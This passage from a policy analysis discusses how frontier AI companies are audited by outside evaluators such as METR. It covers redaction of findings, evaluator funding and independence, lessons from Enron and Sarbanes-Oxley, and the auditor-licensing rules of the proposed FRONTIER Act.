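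This access let METR disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also published criticism of Anthropic's February report, objecting among other things that a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can therefore still publish findings unfavorable to that company.

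The Anthropic review took about 28 weeks of one person's time. If IVOs had to put that much work into each of the four kinds of weapon, at six companies, twice a year, they would do 48 reviews a year, which is enough work for about 29 people. Leading AI companies could easily afford this, but it would be much harder to find 29 people who understand weapons, can test models and have no ties to the companies. Trials with volunteers would need even more staff.

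Reviews like these are useful only if companies respond to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyzes public evidence of how companies have responded to outside evaluations. This evidence leaves out anything a company fixed or ignored without saying so.

### What the company may cut

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence the reviewers could and could not discuss, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

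The redactions are more serious because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and other experts can't check whether they would have read the evidence differently.

OpenAI had similar rights over the Hugging Face report. METR's private version included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Critics objected to the terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

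Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Publishing its research methods would help competitors, and people who think AI is advancing too fast also have reason not to spread techniques that speed it up. A full misuse audit report might also show attackers how to get past a model's filters.

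But these are reasons to limit what an auditor publishes, not what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms.

Who decides what to redact is harder to settle. Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside Anthropic and letting them publish their findings. Under his proposal, the company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact findings in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical.

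In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article in the online journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends heavily on the terms of access. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can decide as it goes along whether evaluators keep their access after a damaging report and whether they can appeal against a redaction.

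The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by giving federal officials the full IVO report on request. A second expert reader could then check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, even if the public could not.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Auditors learn a lot from employees, so it matters whether employees feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

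OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

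Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can legitimately restrict how its staff share secrets, even with an approved evaluator. But employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably say less, and an auditor may not notice what they leave out. A contract could help by specifying which subjects staff may discuss with the auditor and through which channels.

### Who pays and who chooses

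METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR therefore partly depends on a company's products to examine that company.

An auditor that refuses fees still needs developers' goodwill. METR was unusually open about this in the Hugging Face report, where it wrote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though METR stood by its conclusions.

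An auditor's other connections can raise doubts too. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who shares those worries might exaggerate a risk, while one who needs a company's business might play it down. Publishing methods and disagreements helps with both biases.

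In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. The restriction on other business could rule out an accounting firm that also sells a developer tax advice. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree.

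Companies could pay evaluators without controlling their individual decisions. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about what people may post, through a trust that Meta can't revoke. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a board member to assess what AI oversight would need. A trust protects the overseers' current budget, but they may still worry about whether the company will add money when the trust's funds run out.

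A company also gains influence by choosing its auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would pick its own IVO. King argues that competition would reward quality, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and an IVO that did shoddy work could lose its license. But developers also benefit from speed and low prices, which can conflict with the public's interest in finding problems. Without strong licensing, the IVO that asked the fewest questions might attract the most business. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

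An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A government could fund AI audits through a charge on developers and assign the auditors itself, but few auditors are qualified, and rechecking a test of biological misuse would take far longer than rechecking a smokestack.

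### The lesson of Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing went through a crisis over the same conflicts of interest. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

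The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it. The partner in charge of the account had much more at stake. An AI auditor could be in a worse position than either. If its only clients were the six companies in the White House accord and they paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its revenue.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit and required independent board members, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

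This helped, but it didn't end bad audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the board's inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors had detailed accounting standards and decades of experience, and auditors of AI misuse have neither.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that the government approves and the power to withdraw accreditation. Enron's bankruptcy exposed Andersen's failures, but if an auditor wrongly concludes that an AI model is safe and nobody attempts an attack, the mistake may never come to light. The nonprofit would therefore need to inspect audits closely.

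### Licensing the auditors

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the federal government license auditors (IVOs). An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its test methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with changes in AI. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

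The independence requirement could exclude some of the best candidates. King expects IVOs to attract former engineers from major AI companies, who know where to look for problems but may own shares in their old employers or hope to return to them. IVOs would have to report their funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules for IVOs, including the rule on fees that depend on an audit's result. The bill itself bans such fees only for compliance auditors.

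An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's safety standard. It could keep the license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to list every weakness they can imagine so that they can later point to a warning.

The bill protects a licensed IVO from liability unless somebody proves, with clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so victims of a disaster could rarely sue it. Without some protection, few organizations would take the job, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But the protection also removes much of the financial pressure to be careful, so more of the incentive has to come from the threat of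 losing a license.

That threat depends on the Under Secretary's office, which critics consider ill-equipped for its duties. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it. The office would have 180 days to write rules on company frameworks, IVO licenses and changes to models, and would then judge applicants' plans for testing biological and cyber risks. The bill provides no dedicated budget or special authority to hire technical experts at higher pay. An earlier draft gave CAISI a role in the system and, as King notes, authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. By comparison, the accounting oversight board had a budget of about $400 million for 2025.

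The bill's supporters could reply that it is easier to pass a short bill and fund the office later. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can handle and how independent they are. Those reports could show that the system is weak, but someone other than the GAO would have to fix it.

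A shortage of auditors could also delay the audit requirement. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client, so the requirement would never take effect if nobody qualified.

### Auditors for the White House accord

The six companies in the accord have promised to hire auditors much sooner, by December 31, 2026. According to Stan, the commitments the White House published in early December do not name an auditor for any company. It is also unclear whether an existing arrangement, such as METR's access at Anthropic, would fulfill the promise.

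A company could meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm to check its records, a security firm to test its defenses, or a nonprofit to test its models. Only the nonprofit's tests would be likely to produce new evidence about what a model can do, and few nonprofits could test whether a model can help someone build weapons. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance. If those directors choose the auditor and receive the full report, the arrangement under the accord will match one of the main reforms made after Enron.
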